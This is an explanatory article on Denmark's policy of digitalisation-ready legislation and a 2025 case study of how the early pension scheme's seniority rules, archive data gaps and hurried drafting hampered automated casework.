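# Hanne Marie Motzfeldt on Denmark's digitalisation-ready legislation

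## What does Denmark's 2018 agreement on digitalisation-ready legislation require?

Hanne Marie Motzfeldt is professor of administrative law and digitalisation at the University of Copenhagen. According to *Hanne Marie Motzfeldt*, a profile from the Danish engineering newspaper Ingeniøren, her research builds on EU law and covers new technology in public administration, data protection, information security and the digital rights of vulnerable citizens. In *Digitaliseringsklar lovgivning i Danmark* (2025), she and Ulrik Røhl and Ursula Plesner of Copenhagen Business School asked what happens when the ambitions of a Danish policy on how to write laws are put into practice. Their case was an early pension that politicians had promised to base on objective criteria.

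Digitalisation-ready legislation, called "digital-ready legislation" in official English texts, is law drafted so that authorities can administer it wholly or partly by digital means. Denmark's policy rests on a political agreement of 16 January 2018, the Danish government's *Agreement on digital-ready legislation* (*Aftale om digitaliseringsklar lovgivning*). All nine parties then in the Danish Parliament, from the Red-Green Alliance to the Danish People's Party, joined it and promised that new legislation would meet the standard from 1 July 2018. The English translation often renders the standard as "digital by default", which is stronger than the Danish *digitaliseringsklar*, "ready for digitalisation". Røhl and colleagues count Denmark among the first countries to declare such a policy, though Norway and New Zealand have worked on related ideas.

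### Discretion and objective criteria

Much of the policy depends on the distinction between discretion and objective criteria. Discretion (*skøn*) is the freedom a law gives an authority to weigh the circumstances of a case. An objective criterion is a condition that a caseworker or a computer program can check without judgement.

The Agency for Digital Government's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation*, written for the ministries in 2018, illustrates the difference by rewording a condition for a benefit. If the benefit depends on living in Denmark for "the majority of the year", somebody has to decide what that means, including whether holidays abroad count and whether a few days either way matter. The reworded condition, "more than 250 calendar days per year", requires only counting once it is clear what counts as a day.

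The redrafting also changes the rule. A person who spends 200 days in the country has been there for most of the year in the ordinary sense, but fails the new test. Whoever chooses the number decides that case, and every case like it, in advance.

### The government's case

The government had set out its reasons three months before the agreement in a Ministry of Finance proposal, *Enkle regler, mindre bureaukrati* ("Simple rules, less bureaucracy"; Finansministeriet, 2017). The ministry argued that legislators had added so many exceptions that citizens struggled to see what they were entitled to and caseworkers took longer to find out. The act on help for the unemployed covered 8 target groups in 2003 and 14 by 2017, each with its own rules. The 2016 cap on cash benefits had 23 different rates, depending on cohabitation, number of children and type of benefit. Vague terms, such as the ministry's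 examples of "cohabitation" and "watercourse width", made these problems worse. They also make rules harder to automate, because a programmer needs one settled interpretation of a rule before turning it into code.

The ministry used EFI, a shared debt-collection system for the public sector, as a warning example. The authorities introduced EFI in stages from September 2013 and stopped all automatic collection two years later, because the system had in some cases collected debts unlawfully. The ministry named complex law, with special rules for different kinds of debt, as a decisive cause. It cannot have been the only cause, since the ministry also reported that the system held faulty and incomplete data. The ministry cited land registration as a success. A computer system now handles about 83 per cent of filings automatically, most of them within seconds, and about 100 employees deal with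 the rest. That change freed about 200 full-time positions. The government expected digitalisation-ready legislation as a whole to save DKK 1 billion in administrative costs in 2020 and DKK 3 billion in 2025.

The parties adopted most of this reasoning but softened the wording on the most important point. The 2017 proposal was to use objective criteria "rather than discretion". The agreement limits objective rules to cases where they make sense and no professional discretion is needed. The parties gave child welfare and support for particularly marginalised citizens as examples of cases that do need discretion, and argued that more objective rules elsewhere would leave specialists more time for them. They also added a principle on data security, bringing the total from six to seven, and left out the savings targets.

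### The seven principles

Principle 1 requires simple, clear rules. The Agency for Digital Government explains that civil servants drafting a bill should separate the main rule from the exceptions, use the same word for the same thing throughout, and list the steps of any prescribed procedure in the order the caseworker will take them. A simple rule can be longer, because it may take more words to make it unambiguous. Before adding another exception to an old act, a ministry should consider rewriting the act. Exceptions that protect citizens' rights should stay.

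Under Principle 3, rules should make automated casework possible, so that an IT system can process all or part of a citizen's case. Objective criteria help because, the agency explains, a system can make a decision only once it is settled which facts are relevant and what legal effect each has. If one element of a decision calls for discretion, a caseworker can handle that element while the system does the rest. Drafters should also keep the law technology-neutral, for example by writing "give notification of" instead of "letter", which may tie an authority to one way of working. An authority that automates its casework must still follow administrative law. It has to give reasons, offer guidance and hear the citizen, and the citizen must be able to understand the decision well enough to judge whether to complain.

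Under Principle 4, authorities should share concepts and reuse data. The agency gives "household income" as an example of a deceptively simple term, because drafters have to decide who belongs to the household and what counts as income. Once they have, "income" should as far as possible mean the same in every act. If a public register already holds suitable information, the ministry should word the law so that authorities can use it. If none does, the ministry should consider a similar concept for which data exist. The rules for assigning a payment to a particular month should also follow the registers, such as eIndkomst, the national income register.

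The three principles depend on one another. The 250-day condition is clear, so it satisfies principle 1, and it is objective, so it satisfies that part of principle 3. But unless a register records where people spend their days, a caseworker will have to ask for travel documents and judge whether they are good enough, so little of the process can be automated. Similarly, even a complete income register will not settle a case if the act defines income slightly differently. Each exception that a drafter adds to the text also adds a branch to the program, and often another fact that somebody must find. Røhl and colleagues also describe the principles as closely connected, and say the aim is legal texts that officials can turn into quantitative requirements and calculations.

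Barsel.dk, a scheme that reimburses private employers who pay wages during parental leave, comes close to the ideal, and Finansministeriet used it as a model. The scheme calculates each company's contribution from what the company already pays into ATP, Denmark's compulsory supplementary pension scheme. When an employee receives parental benefit from Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays out many Danish benefits, the employer normally gets the reimbursement without applying. If the leave changes, the system recalculates. This works because another authority has already established and recorded the event that triggers the payment, which is the case for few social rules.

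Principle 4 has a drawback that the official texts hardly discuss. A ministry that starts from the available data may end up measuring what the registers hold instead of what Parliament had in mind. The gain in speed and consistency is probably worth a small difference between the two, but when the difference is larger, the ministry is making a policy choice when it picks a register.

The other four principles deal mostly with the surroundings of the rules:

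- Principle 2: the law must support digital communication, with other channels for people who cannot use it.
- Principle 5: drafters must consider the security of citizens' data while they are still preparing the bill.
- Principle 6: authorities must use existing public infrastructure, such as the national digital identity and Digital Post, the state's secure mailbox, before they build systems of their own.
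- Principle 7: the law must allow authorities to use IT to prevent fraud and errors, for instance by checking an applicant's information against public registers.

Principles 2 and 7 still affect automation. A paper application interrupts a digital process at its first step, and checking information against a register requires the same legal access to data as making the decision.

### The procedure

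The parties introduced a mandatory implementation assessment to give the principles some force. For bills from the parliamentary year 2018/19 onwards, the responsible ministry must describe in the explanatory notes to Parliament what the bill will require of public bodies, IT systems and data. The duty also covers political negotiations and cases that go to the government's economic and coordination committees, because a political deal may lock in awkward exceptions before lawyers start drafting.

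The Danish version of the guidance, *Vejledning om digitaliseringsklar lovgivning* (2018) by Digitaliseringsstyrelsen (the agency's Danish name), gives the fullest account of the method, which has three steps. The first is screening, where the ministry checks whether the bill changes how authorities work, their IT systems or their use of data. If it changes none of these, as may be the case with a bill that grants citizenship, the ministry simply notes this. If there are consequences, the ministry moves on to scoping, where it works out whom they affect and how. In the third step, the assessment itself, it describes the consequences, quantifies them as far as it can, and marks them as positive or negative. If the bill departs from one of the seven principles, the ministry must explain which consideration it is protecting and why it could not do so within the principles.

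The assessment includes the timetable. The date on which the law takes effect should leave enough time to translate the act into requirements for an IT system, to program, test and correct that system, and perhaps to run a public tender first. If the ministry cannot yet make a thorough estimate of the time needed, the agency suggests that it consider leaving the date open and setting it later by executive order.

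A bill's effects on citizens are less prominent. The parties wanted ministries to ask whether automation might make casework worse for the individual, but the agency placed the answer outside the section on public implementation, under a separate heading on administrative consequences for citizens. In Regeringen's *Aftale om ambitiøs og ansvarlig strategi for Danmarks digitale udvikling* (2024), a later agreement on digital strategy, eleven parties decided to examine whether the work on digitalisation-ready legislation as a whole should focus more on how a bill affects citizens and businesses.

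The 2018 agreement set up a central unit, now a secretariat within the Agency for Digital Government, to follow up on ministries' assessments. A ministry whose bill has implementation consequences should send the secretariat a draft six weeks before public consultation, a deadline that ministries have seldom met. The secretariat considers whether the ministry needs to describe the consequences more fully and replies with a letter that may recommend changes to the bill's text. Outside bodies can comment on the ministry's assessment during the public consultation. A ministry can skip the secretariat's review for an urgent bill if it gives notice beforehand. Executive orders, which often contain the detailed rules, should also follow the seven principles, but ministries do not send them to the secretariat.

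This unit was meant to monitor whether legislation became digitalisation-ready. Røhl and colleagues report that it has had four to five full-time employees and does not rule on whether a new law complies with the principles. Nobody else formally reviews the quality of the assessments either, and as far as they know, no ministry has ever faced a sanction for a poor one. They nevertheless regard the guidance as an important working tool that undoubtedly influences how ministries write bills. That seems right, but this influence depends on habit and advice, and ministries tend to depart from their habits when a minister is in a hurry.

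### How far the agreement binds

The agreement is a political commitment. A law that ignores all seven principles is still valid, even though the Ministry of Justice has since written the principles into its guidance on the quality of legislation. Røhl and colleagues suggest that the agreement might, at most, carry some weight in interpreting an act.

The principles are not absolute, and most are slightly weaker in the guidance than in the agreement. Legislation "must be" simple and clear in the agreement but "should be" in the Agency for Digital Government's guidance, under which authorities should reuse concepts and data only where possible. Røhl and colleagues conclude that ministries have to weigh the principles against other considerations, including professional discretion, data security and the rule-of-law guarantees that protect individuals against the authorities. The agency's web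 page *What is digital-ready legislation?* is stricter, allowing departures only for specific considerations, "such as the best interests of the child". A civil servant could take this to mean that few exceptions are allowed, which is hard to reconcile with the agreement.

Even where discretion is justified, the agency wants ministries to study past decisions to see how much of it they need. If caseworkers have always granted a benefit in certain typical situations, those situations can become objective main criteria in the law, and a system can handle them. Discretion then remains for a "residual group" of cases that fit none of the criteria, which the authority can pick out and handle manually. The agency accepts that decisions about a child's contact with its parents after a divorce require the authority to look at the particular family.

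Most of social law falls between those two situations, and ministries have no general test for it. In March 2018, when the guidance was still a draft, the Danish legal think tank Justitia asked for a test of when a ministry can responsibly replace professional discretion with objective criteria. A member of Parliament put the request to Sophie Løhde, the minister for public sector innovation. She declined it in her written answer to the finance committee, Finansministeriet's *Svar på Finansudvalgets spørgsmål nr. 289 (alm. del) af 12. april 2018* (2018), but said that most of Justitia's other points were already in the draft. She wrote that the choice of rules is a political decision, and that ministries should set objective criteria after considering the specific circumstances and whether the change is defensible from a rule-of-law point of view.

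## Why did an early pension built on objective criteria need such complicated rules?

Early pension (*tidlig pension*) lets people retire up to three years before the state pension age after a long working life. The Social Democrats made it a central promise before the 2019 election. Their campaign featured Arne Juhl, a 59-year-old brewery worker who had worked for many years but had no right to retire early with public support, and Danes came to call the scheme the "Arne pension". The party wanted a "genuine right" based on objective criteria. The scheme was meant to help people worn out by work, but the authorities would count applicants' years on the labour market, which the law calls seniority, rather than assess how worn out they were.

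The Social Democrats won the election and formed a minority government. In October 2020, they agreed on the scheme with two other parties. Under the agreement, citizens would apply through a digital self-service system and the authorities would automate the casework as far as possible. The parties even discussed which registers could supply the data and the weaknesses of the ATP records.

Røhl and colleagues' study, published in Nordisk Administrativt Tidsskrift (vol. 102, no. 1) in March 2025, is a case study of how one political promise became law and then casework. They read the agreement, the act, its preparatory works and the executive orders, and used access requests to get documents and correspondence from the authorities. They chose early pension partly because the government's prestige depended on the scheme, which gave officials a strong reason to make it work. If digitalisation-ready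 rules are hard to write under those conditions, they are probably hard to write elsewhere.

The authors, however, chose three parts of the scheme that had been particularly hard to reconcile with the 2018 principles: the seniority rules, access to old records and the deduction for other income. Studying the hardest parts is a sensible way to find out what caused the problems, but it cannot show how much of the scheme worked well.

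### Counting the years

The basic requirement is easy to state. The Social Pensions Act, in the consolidated version from Retsinformation (2024), the state's legal database, sets these thresholds:

| Date of birth | One year of pension | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1955 to 1964 | 42 years' seniority | 43 | 44 |
| 1965 to 1968 | 43 | 44 | 45 |
| 1969 to 1970 | 44 | 45 | 46 |

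For people born in 1971 or later, the requirement will follow the state pension age.

Seniority counts from the sixteenth birthday until six years before state pension age, or seven years before it for people born in 1963, 1964, 1967 and 1968. For everyone in the top row, that is the 45 years from age 16 to 61, and they need 44 years of seniority to get three years of pension. An applicant can therefore be missing at most one year, so a few months of undocumented work in the 1970s may decide the case.

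For employees, the calculation starts with ATP contributions. Take an adult, divide the year's contribution by the full annual contribution, and multiply by 2 for the years 1971 to 1977 or by 1.5 from 1978 onwards. No calendar year can give more than one year of seniority. As a formula:

seniority = min(1, k × contribution ÷ full contribution), where k is 2 up to 1977 and 1.5 after that.

The same work is therefore worth different amounts in different years:

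| Share of a full contribution | Seniority in 1976 | Seniority in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 0.5 years | 0.375 years |
| One third | 0.667 years | 0.5 years |
| 60 per cent | 1 year | 0.9 years |

The multiplier corrects for part-time work, according to STAR's *Eksempler på beregning af anciennitet til tidlig pension* (2021), a set of 17 worked examples from the Danish labour market agency. Somebody who worked two thirds of full time in 1985 is credited with the whole year. The correction does not apply to people aged 16 and 17, so for them a 25 per cent contribution counts as 0.25 years.

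At least some of the complexity comes from bad drafting. This formula is hard to extract from section 26 i of the act, which has eleven subsections. Subsection 4 grants a full year for at least two thirds of a full contribution and half a year for one third. A 60 per cent contribution gives 0.9 years, but the multiplier that produces this figure comes five subsections later, so a reader of subsection 4 would naturally conclude that it gives half a year. Udbetaling Danmark appears to apply the multiplier, since an appeal decision from Ankestyrelsen (2023), the National Social Appeals Board, mentions an adult with 0.938 years for 1980. Subsection 5 repeats subsection 4's fractions for the years from 1993, and subsection 7 repeats subsection 6.

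### Work that left no ATP record

Most of the other rules exist because ATP contributions cover only part of what people do between 16 and 61. One of STAR's examples is a cleaner who had three jobs in 1985, each for seven or eight hours a week. None of the jobs had enough hours for the employer to owe ATP contributions, so the register has no record of her for that year, although she says she worked 23 hours a week.

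The act bases seniority in such cases on hours per month. Between September 1977 and 1992, an adult earned one and a half months of seniority for a month with at least 130 hours, one month for 87 to 129 hours, and half a month for 43 to 86. Other bands apply before and after that period, and to people under 18. The cleaner can produce only some of her payslips, but her annual tax statement shows wages of 60,000 kroner. STAR converts these wages into 84 hours a month, so she earns half a year of seniority for that year.

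The self-employed earn seniority from their net profit, and can move some of it from a good year to a bad one. Parents get 52 weeks of seniority for each birth or adoption. A list of 19 benefits and other periods includes unemployment benefit, sickness benefit, military service and education after the age of 40. Røhl and colleagues count 64 sections in the executive order on seniority, in addition to those in the act.

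### The complaints

In August 2023 Ankestyrelsen used five complaints to settle, in decision of principle 21-23, how Udbetaling Danmark should calculate and document seniority. It found mistakes in all five cases.

Two of the mistakes concerned a conversion rate, the fixed hourly wage used to convert income into hours when the applicant's actual hours are unknown. For the last months of 1977, Udbetaling Danmark had used the 1978 rate of 36.21 kroner instead of 32.84. One of the two applicants had been credited with 43.985 years, less than a week short of the 44 needed for a third year of pension. Spread evenly over 1977, this applicant's income of 17,404 kroner comes to about 40 hours a month at the wrong rate and 44 at the right one. A 16-year-old needed 43 hours a month to earn any credit toward the pension. The Board sent the case back but warned that the new decision might be the same.

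In another case Udbetaling Danmark had failed to round 42.72 hours up to 43, so the applicant lost a third of a month's seniority in each of three months. He was still below 44 years after the correction. The Board upheld the result in three of the five cases and changed it in only one. Røhl and colleagues read the decision as a sign that the authority, too, found the rules difficult. That seems fair, but the Board selects such cases for their legal interest, so they cannot show how often ordinary decisions are wrong.

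The Board itself got a threshold wrong in one case. Its summary applied 43 hours a month to the period from January to August 1977, while its detailed reasoning used 65 hours, the correct figure under the act. The error didn't affect the outcome because the applicant had worked 21 to 24 hours a month, below both thresholds.

A later decision, number 32-23, dealt with a rule that leaves no room for judgement. In the first and last year of the counting period, an applicant can earn no more than the share of the year that falls within the period. Ankestyrelsen (2023) agreed with Udbetaling Danmark that an applicant whose period ended on 19 April 2022 could get only 109/365, or 0.299 years, for that year, even though work and benefits before that date added up to 0.622. It accepted the authority's use of the cap in all three complaints, though one applicant gained a year of pension because of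 new evidence about income. But it criticised Udbetaling Danmark for citing sections 1 to 64 of the executive order as the basis for a decision, a range too broad to be much help to a citizen who wants to check it. In the same case, Udbetaling Danmark had again used 36.21 kroner for 1977.

### Judgement returns as evidence

Parliament had removed discretion over the outcome, so once the facts of an applicant's working life are settled, the length of the pension can be calculated. But where the registers are incomplete or wrong, someone has to judge whether the applicant has sufficiently proved those facts, which is called evidential assessment (*bevisskøn*).

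Under the original version of the executive order, Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Bekendtgørelse om optjening, beregning og dokumentation af anciennitet* (2021), caseworkers should consider the type of document, whether a public authority issued it, whether several independent documents support each other, and how long the period is, since a longer period calls for greater certainty. They should also consider whether the material as a whole seems reasonable and sufficiently valid, which is a far less objective criterion than "more than 250 calendar days".

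In one of STAR's examples, an applicant says he worked 40 hours a week in March 1980. He has a payslip that doesn't state his hours, a statement from a former colleague and a photograph of a young man at a conveyor belt. This is not enough, so he is credited with 15 hours a week, calculated from his pay. Another applicant has only a newspaper cutting about his passing the final test as a smith in 1975, which names him, his employer and the three-year apprenticeship. He gets seniority for the whole apprenticeship. Both results seem reasonable, but a caseworker had to weigh the evidence to reach them.

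The standard of proof also varies. If the ATP register shows a partial contribution that the applicant disputes, the applicant must document the error. If it shows no contribution, it may be enough to show that the applicant probably worked. For work at age 16 or 17 without contributions, income records alone are enough, because Ankestyrelsen considers it likely that people that young had no income other than wages.

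Only one applicant in decision 21-23 won outright, on evidence of this kind: income records from 1975 to 1977, an employer's confirmation of work in the building trade from August 1976, and a reference to a statistical yearbook with the average wages of young workers. The Board accepted that the applicant had probably been in the trade since February 1975 and had earned the average youth wage, at first 8.89 kroner an hour. Dividing the 1975 income by that wage gave about 180 hours of work a month, whereas the standard conversion rate for that year, 24.61 kroner, would have given about 65. The applicant ended up with 44.111 years and a third year of pension.

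In decision 32-23, the Board explains that the standard rate for 1977 is an average hourly wage for men, so it understates the hours of anyone who earned less, especially teenagers. The rate looks objective and is easy to apply, but Udbetaling Danmark can correct the understatement only by looking at the individual case. The Board now requires it to make "a concrete and individual assessment" of whether an applicant has shown that their stated working hours or hourly pay are probable.

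### Could Parliament have chosen a cruder rule?

Røhl and colleagues mainly argue that rules cannot be both simple and objective if the reality they apply to is not simple. Applicants for early pension had led many different working lives, and the drafters had to write a rule for each situation to cover them all without leaving anything to discretion.

The authors connect this to the Danish legal scholar Viggo Bentzon, who in *Skøn og regel* ("Discretion and rule", 1914) called the opposition between regularity and individualisation the deepest in the law. Regularity means deciding cases by the same general rule, and individualisation means fitting the decision to the person. Bentzon placed the two on a scale where more of one means less of the other. The seniority rules look like an attempt to have both. Each new provision fits the general rule a little more closely to the individual, until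 there are so many that applying them takes expertise.

The argument is too strong if taken literally. Parliament could simply have granted one year of seniority for each year with a full ATP contribution. That rule is objective, and a computer could apply it in seconds. But it would have excluded the cleaner with three jobs, most of the self-employed, people who had worked abroad, and many who had been on parental leave, ill or unemployed for part of a year. It would also have ignored most work by 16- and 17-year-olds before September 1977, because employers did not have to pay ATP for them until then, even though the Arne pension was meant for people who started work at 16.

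Parliament chose a crude rule for those early years. Everyone born before September 1959 gets 1.125 years of credit for the two years when they were 16 and 17, whether or not they worked. Those born in the next two years get 9/16 of a month for each month before September 1977 when they were 16 or 17. This is generous to someone who was at school, but someone who worked full time for both years would lose 0.875 years, nearly all the slack that the 44-year requirement allows. Parliament therefore let applicants replace the flat credit with a higher figure if they could document it, which again meant relying on evidence such as payslips and newspaper cuttings.

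A cruder rule could also have been too generous, for example by counting every year with any ATP contribution as a full year. It would have cost more and given the pension to people with fairly short working lives, and the cleaner would still have received no credit for 1985.

Parliament could not write a simple, objective rule that also picked out the people it wanted to help. Røhl and colleagues make nearly the same argument when they write that political wishes may rule out simple and objective wording if the law is to have the intended effect. The argument is convincing in that form. It also means complicated rules are partly a political choice, because somebody decided that each of these groups should count.

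A program can apply eleven subsections as long as it has the data, so complicated rules do not in themselves prevent automation. They are mostly a problem for people. Røhl and colleagues note that many citizens found it hard to see what they were entitled to and how to prove it.

### An unusual case?

Few public benefits depend on what somebody did at age 16 in 1975, and Røhl and colleagues acknowledge that early pension is unusual in needing data that are so hard to get. They still expect similar difficulties elsewhere, because laws often regulate complicated areas of life, and they ask whether many other schemes also depend on partly missing data.

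Another provision of the same act suggests how much the lack of old data complicated the rules. Before they retire, applicants must keep a connection to the labour market for nine months. An employee meets this condition if the employer has reported 39 paid hours a month to the income register, so no multipliers or old payslips are needed. If a register had held everyone's hours since 1971, a similar rule could have replaced much of the seniority calculation for employees, and the hours from the cleaner's three jobs would have been added together.

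Yet even this provision lists eight forms of employment, including subsidised jobs, sickness benefit and parental leave, and has separate rules for members of unemployment insurance funds and for people insured abroad. Better data would have made the seniority rules much shorter, but Parliament would still have had to decide what counted as work.

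## How did missing data and a hurried bill obstruct automation?

The plan for early pension depended on registers that Udbetaling Danmark could search electronically. ATP contributions came first, then other registers, and only then the applicant's own papers or old records in the National Archives (Rigsarkivet). In November 2020, while the bill was before Parliament, the Ministry of Employment wrote in Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Høringsnotat til L 104* (2020), its published reply to comments on the draft, that it expected applicants would seldom need to document anything themselves. Trade unions, unemployment insurance funds and organisations for older and disabled people had just told the ministry that they were worried about the documentation requirements, including how people would prove that they had drawn unemployment benefit in the 1970s.

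### Old records in the National Archives

Røhl and colleagues report that far more applicants than expected needed extra records. They give no figures and cite a consultation response from DaneAge, an organisation for older people, but the ministry's later budget suggests that the need was large. The ministry planned for up to 28,500 requests to the Archives in 2021 and 2022. It had expected about 24,000 people to use the pension in 2022. The figures are not directly comparable because people can apply years before they retire.

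Searching the Archives was slow because staff usually had to find a person's records by hand, as the Archives preserves data by moving them out of the original IT systems into standard formats. The records were also often incomplete. An annual tax statement may give somebody's income without separating wages from benefits, and the type of income affects how seniority is calculated. In one of the five complaints in Ankestyrelsen's decision 21-23, the archived records did not specify the type of income. The applicant's own account of the working hours was not enough, so the work earned no seniority.

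Archive law made the wait longer. Citizens had a right to see archived data about themselves, but the authority that had originally handled the data had to decide on each request, and in special cases the Danish Data Protection Agency also had to consent. The Archives had to take requests in the order they arrived, so pension applicants got no priority. Udbetaling Danmark, meanwhile, had six months to decide a case. Røhl and colleagues add that the application date affected when the pension could start, so delays put applicants' legal position at risk.

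When applications opened on 1 August 2021, the Archives had a special form ready listing the registers most likely to help. From 15 September, Udbetaling Danmark used an existing power to fetch the records itself if the applicant consented. Three weeks later the government proposed a more permanent solution in Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om social pension* (2021), which would let the Archives decide on pension requests itself and handle them outside the ordinary queue. Parliament passed the adopted text, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om social pension* (2021), on 9 November, and it took effect on 15 November. The government set aside 12.1 million kroner for the work, about 425 kroner for each of the 28,500 requests.

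According to Rigsarkivet's meeting minutes, *Referat 30. november* (2022), Udbetaling Danmark and STAR identified the gaps in their documentation. The Archives then found the missing information in old data from the tax authority, Statistics Denmark and others, and built the "Arne database" from selected data in 150 archived datasets.

Applicants gave up some protection in return for speed. They could not appeal the Archives' decision to another administrative authority, and the Archives did not have to supply all the background information that EU data protection law normally requires. Applicants who wanted these protections could still use the ordinary route. The ministry wrote that the amendment largely met the principles on automated casework and reuse of data, because it allowed for a self-service system in which applicants could retrieve their own records. It conceded that searches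 in paper archives would still take time. Udbetaling Danmark still had to judge whether the records were sufficient evidence.

Røhl and colleagues argue that the drafters of the 2020 bill should have looked into archive law and the Archives' technical set-up. The fourth principle, on reuse of data, seems to require at least that. When the ministry asked the Archives for comments, the Archives replied that it could supply relevant data, in digital form or through a web solution, subject to archive law, but did not mention the queue. Better preparation could have removed the queue before anybody applied, but it could not have produced a record of the kind of income somebody had in 1975 if no register had kept it.

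### Which month do earnings belong to?

People on early pension may work, but their pension falls by 64 per cent of what they earn above an allowance of 24,000 kroner a year. Udbetaling Danmark makes the deduction monthly, so it has to assign every payment to a month.

Most Danish pensions use the tax month, when the income becomes taxable. Early pension uses the month to which the earnings relate. If somebody works extra shifts in March and the employer pays for them in April, the tax month is April but the early pension deduction belongs to March. The tax month always appears in the income register, eIndkomst, and the other month does not. Udbetaling Danmark therefore has to assume a month and can automate the payment only provisionally.

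ATP, which administers Udbetaling Danmark, had raised the matter during the consultation. Røhl and colleagues report that it preferred the tax month for administrative reasons. According to Beskæftigelsesministeriet's summary, ATP assumed that income would be counted by the date it was reported to the income register, because this matched the other pensions, and asked for confirmation in an executive order. It also asked the ministry to define income so that a system could find it automatically, without an individual assessment. The ministry replied that wages would count in the month the employer reported them.

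But the explanatory notes to the bill referred to another benefit, *fleksydelse*, which uses the month to which earnings relate, and nobody corrected them. When STAR drafted the executive order on payments in May 2021, it concluded that the notes outweighed the ministry's reply. Røhl and colleagues, who found this in emails between STAR and ATP, infer that the ministry had accepted ATP's point and then failed to correct the notes. But STAR wrote that the reply to ATP had been mistaken, so perhaps the ministry never meant to change the rule. Either way, Parliament passed the bill with two official explanations that contradicted each other.

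The tax month also has drawbacks. ATP pointed out that if an employer reports March wages late, the March pension is not reduced and the April pension may be reduced for both months. It also expected that an employee could end up with more pension than a self-employed person with the same annual earnings, because wages reduce the pension only in the month they are reported. Røhl and colleagues partly answer the first point by noting that the deduction comes when the pensioner has the money. The tax month still looks like the better choice for a scheme meant to run on register data.

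### Was haste to blame?

The government wanted the first pensions paid from January 2022, and it moved quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October 2020 | The government and its partners agree on the pension |
| 4 November | The ministry sends a draft bill out for consultation |
| 18 November | The consultation closes at noon, and the minister introduces the bill the same day |
| 24 November | The ministry publishes its reply to the comments |
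| 15 December | The parliamentary employment committee delivers its report |
| 1 January 2021 | The act takes effect |
| 1 August 2021 | Applications open |

In *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, the written introduction of the bill, employment minister Hummelgaard (2020) names three partners: the Danish People's Party, the Socialist People's Party and the Red-Green Alliance. Røhl and colleagues count only two.

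To meet the usual six-week deadline, the ministry would have had to send the secretariat a draft by 23 September, more than two weeks before there was an agreement to draft from. Røhl and colleagues call the secretariat's review of this bill extraordinarily short.

The Danish Institute for Human Rights criticised the ministry for consulting on a bill while introducing it. DaneAge thought more time would have made the text more precise and easier to read, and suggested a separate act on early pension. The ministry answered that the political agreement required a quick start. It said there was no time to consider a separate act, though it also had legal reasons for keeping all the pensions together. It added that comments could still lead to amendments.

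The minister proposed 44 changes to his own bill and corrected its economic estimates, according to Beskæftigelsesudvalget's committee report, *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om social pension* (2020). Some of these changes were improvements that ATP had asked for, so their number alone is a poor measure of the bill's quality. The wrong cross-references in the early pension rules, which the 2021 amendment had to repair, are a better sign of haste.

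The documents show that the process was fast, that the ministry could not finish the consultation in time, and that mistakes remained in the law. The claim that the speed caused the problems with the archives and the income rule is an inference, which Røhl and colleagues word cautiously. They write that the failure to map data needs "seems" connected with the hurried process, and that the wish to show political drive and avoid accusations of a broken promise "apparently" created the time pressure. Their sources did not include interviews with the people who drafted the bill.

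Some of the evidence suggests causes other than haste. The ministry had ATP's comments on the income rule before Parliament voted. In the same reply it promised to expand the explanatory notes on another provision through an amendment, so it could have cleared up the contradiction the same way. Seven months also passed between the act taking effect and the first applications, yet the ministry did not send out its draft amendment on archive access until September 2021. A longer consultation might not have helped if the Archives had given the same general answer.

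Haste probably made both problems more likely. It left little time to compare texts or to run a trial calculation on a sample of future applicants, which could have shown how many had gaps in their records. But the ministry also underestimated the data problem after several organisations had raised it, so more time would have helped only if someone had used it to check how serious the problem was.

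### How other bills have fared

Other bills besides early pension also reached the secretariat late. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) found that ministries met the six-week deadline for 10 of 100 bills in the 2019/20 parliamentary year, down from 26 of 118 the year before. The agency partly blamed the June 2019 election, which shortened the time for preparing bills. Røhl and colleagues, citing a 2024 report by Justitia, see a more general tendency in Denmark for consultations to overlap with the parliamentary process and for ministries to depart from the usual deadlines.

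Yet the same evaluation reported growing use of the principles. These are its figures for three of them, as shares of the bills that the secretariat received:

| Principle | Relevant, 2018/19 | Followed, 2018/19 | Relevant, 2019/20 | Followed, 2019/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and clear rules | 42% | 24% | 51% | 31% |
| Automated casework | 46% | 9% | 52% | 31% |
| Shared concepts and reuse of data | 32% | 14% | 44% | 26% |

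Among bills to which the principle of automated casework was relevant, the share that followed it rose from about 20 to 60 per cent. For the principle of simple and clear rules, the share rose only from 57 to 61 per cent. Both figures assume that a bill can follow a principle only if the principle is relevant to it. They are based on the agency's own ratings of bills, so they do not show whether authorities later managed to automate the work.

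The agency also sent a questionnaire to 87 civil servants who draft bills, 36 of whom completed it, and interviewed eight of the 16 senior officials it had invited. The samples are small, but the answers fit the early pension case well. Six of the eight officials said it had not been possible to identify the consequences for implementation early in the political process. Several noted that by the time they write a bill, politicians have often settled the essential points. With early pension, the agreement had already fixed the starting date and the six-month limit for decisions. When ATP asked for nine months, because some registers lag by a month or two, the ministry referred to the agreement, but it did allow a temporary limit of 12 months for younger applicants.

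### The 2025 review

The 2024 agreement on digital strategy led to a new review, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Afdækning af indsatsen for digitaliseringsklar lovgivning* (May 2025). The agency examined the existing programme, consulted organisations that represent citizens and businesses as well as specialists in fields such as data ethics and IT development, and tested its conclusions with ministries. Unlike Røhl and colleagues, who followed one law into practice, the agency did not follow a sample of laws.

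The agency concluded that the programme works well and has contributed to simpler rules. Ministries adopt about 80 per cent of the secretariat's recommendations in full or in part, and the share of bills that need recommendations is falling. But the agency was judging its own programme, and adopting a recommendation may only mean describing a bill's consequences more fully.

The review identified five areas for improvement: better assessments of a bill's consequences, earlier attention to implementation, more attention to the people affected, more consistent concepts across laws, and regular revision of old acts. No ministry worked systematically on revising old acts. The agency saw the greatest potential in complex bills, such as those that need data from several sources or depend on other legislation. It also found that ministries do not always test their assumptions about data, IT development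 and timetables early enough. This description also fits early pension, which the review does not discuss.

One of its examples of success is inflation relief for vulnerable families with children, which the government and three other parties agreed on in February 2023. Families received a tax-free lump sum if they met objective criteria, including the number of children living at home and whether a parent received certain benefits. Public registers already held this information, so the authorities could pay most families automatically, without an application.

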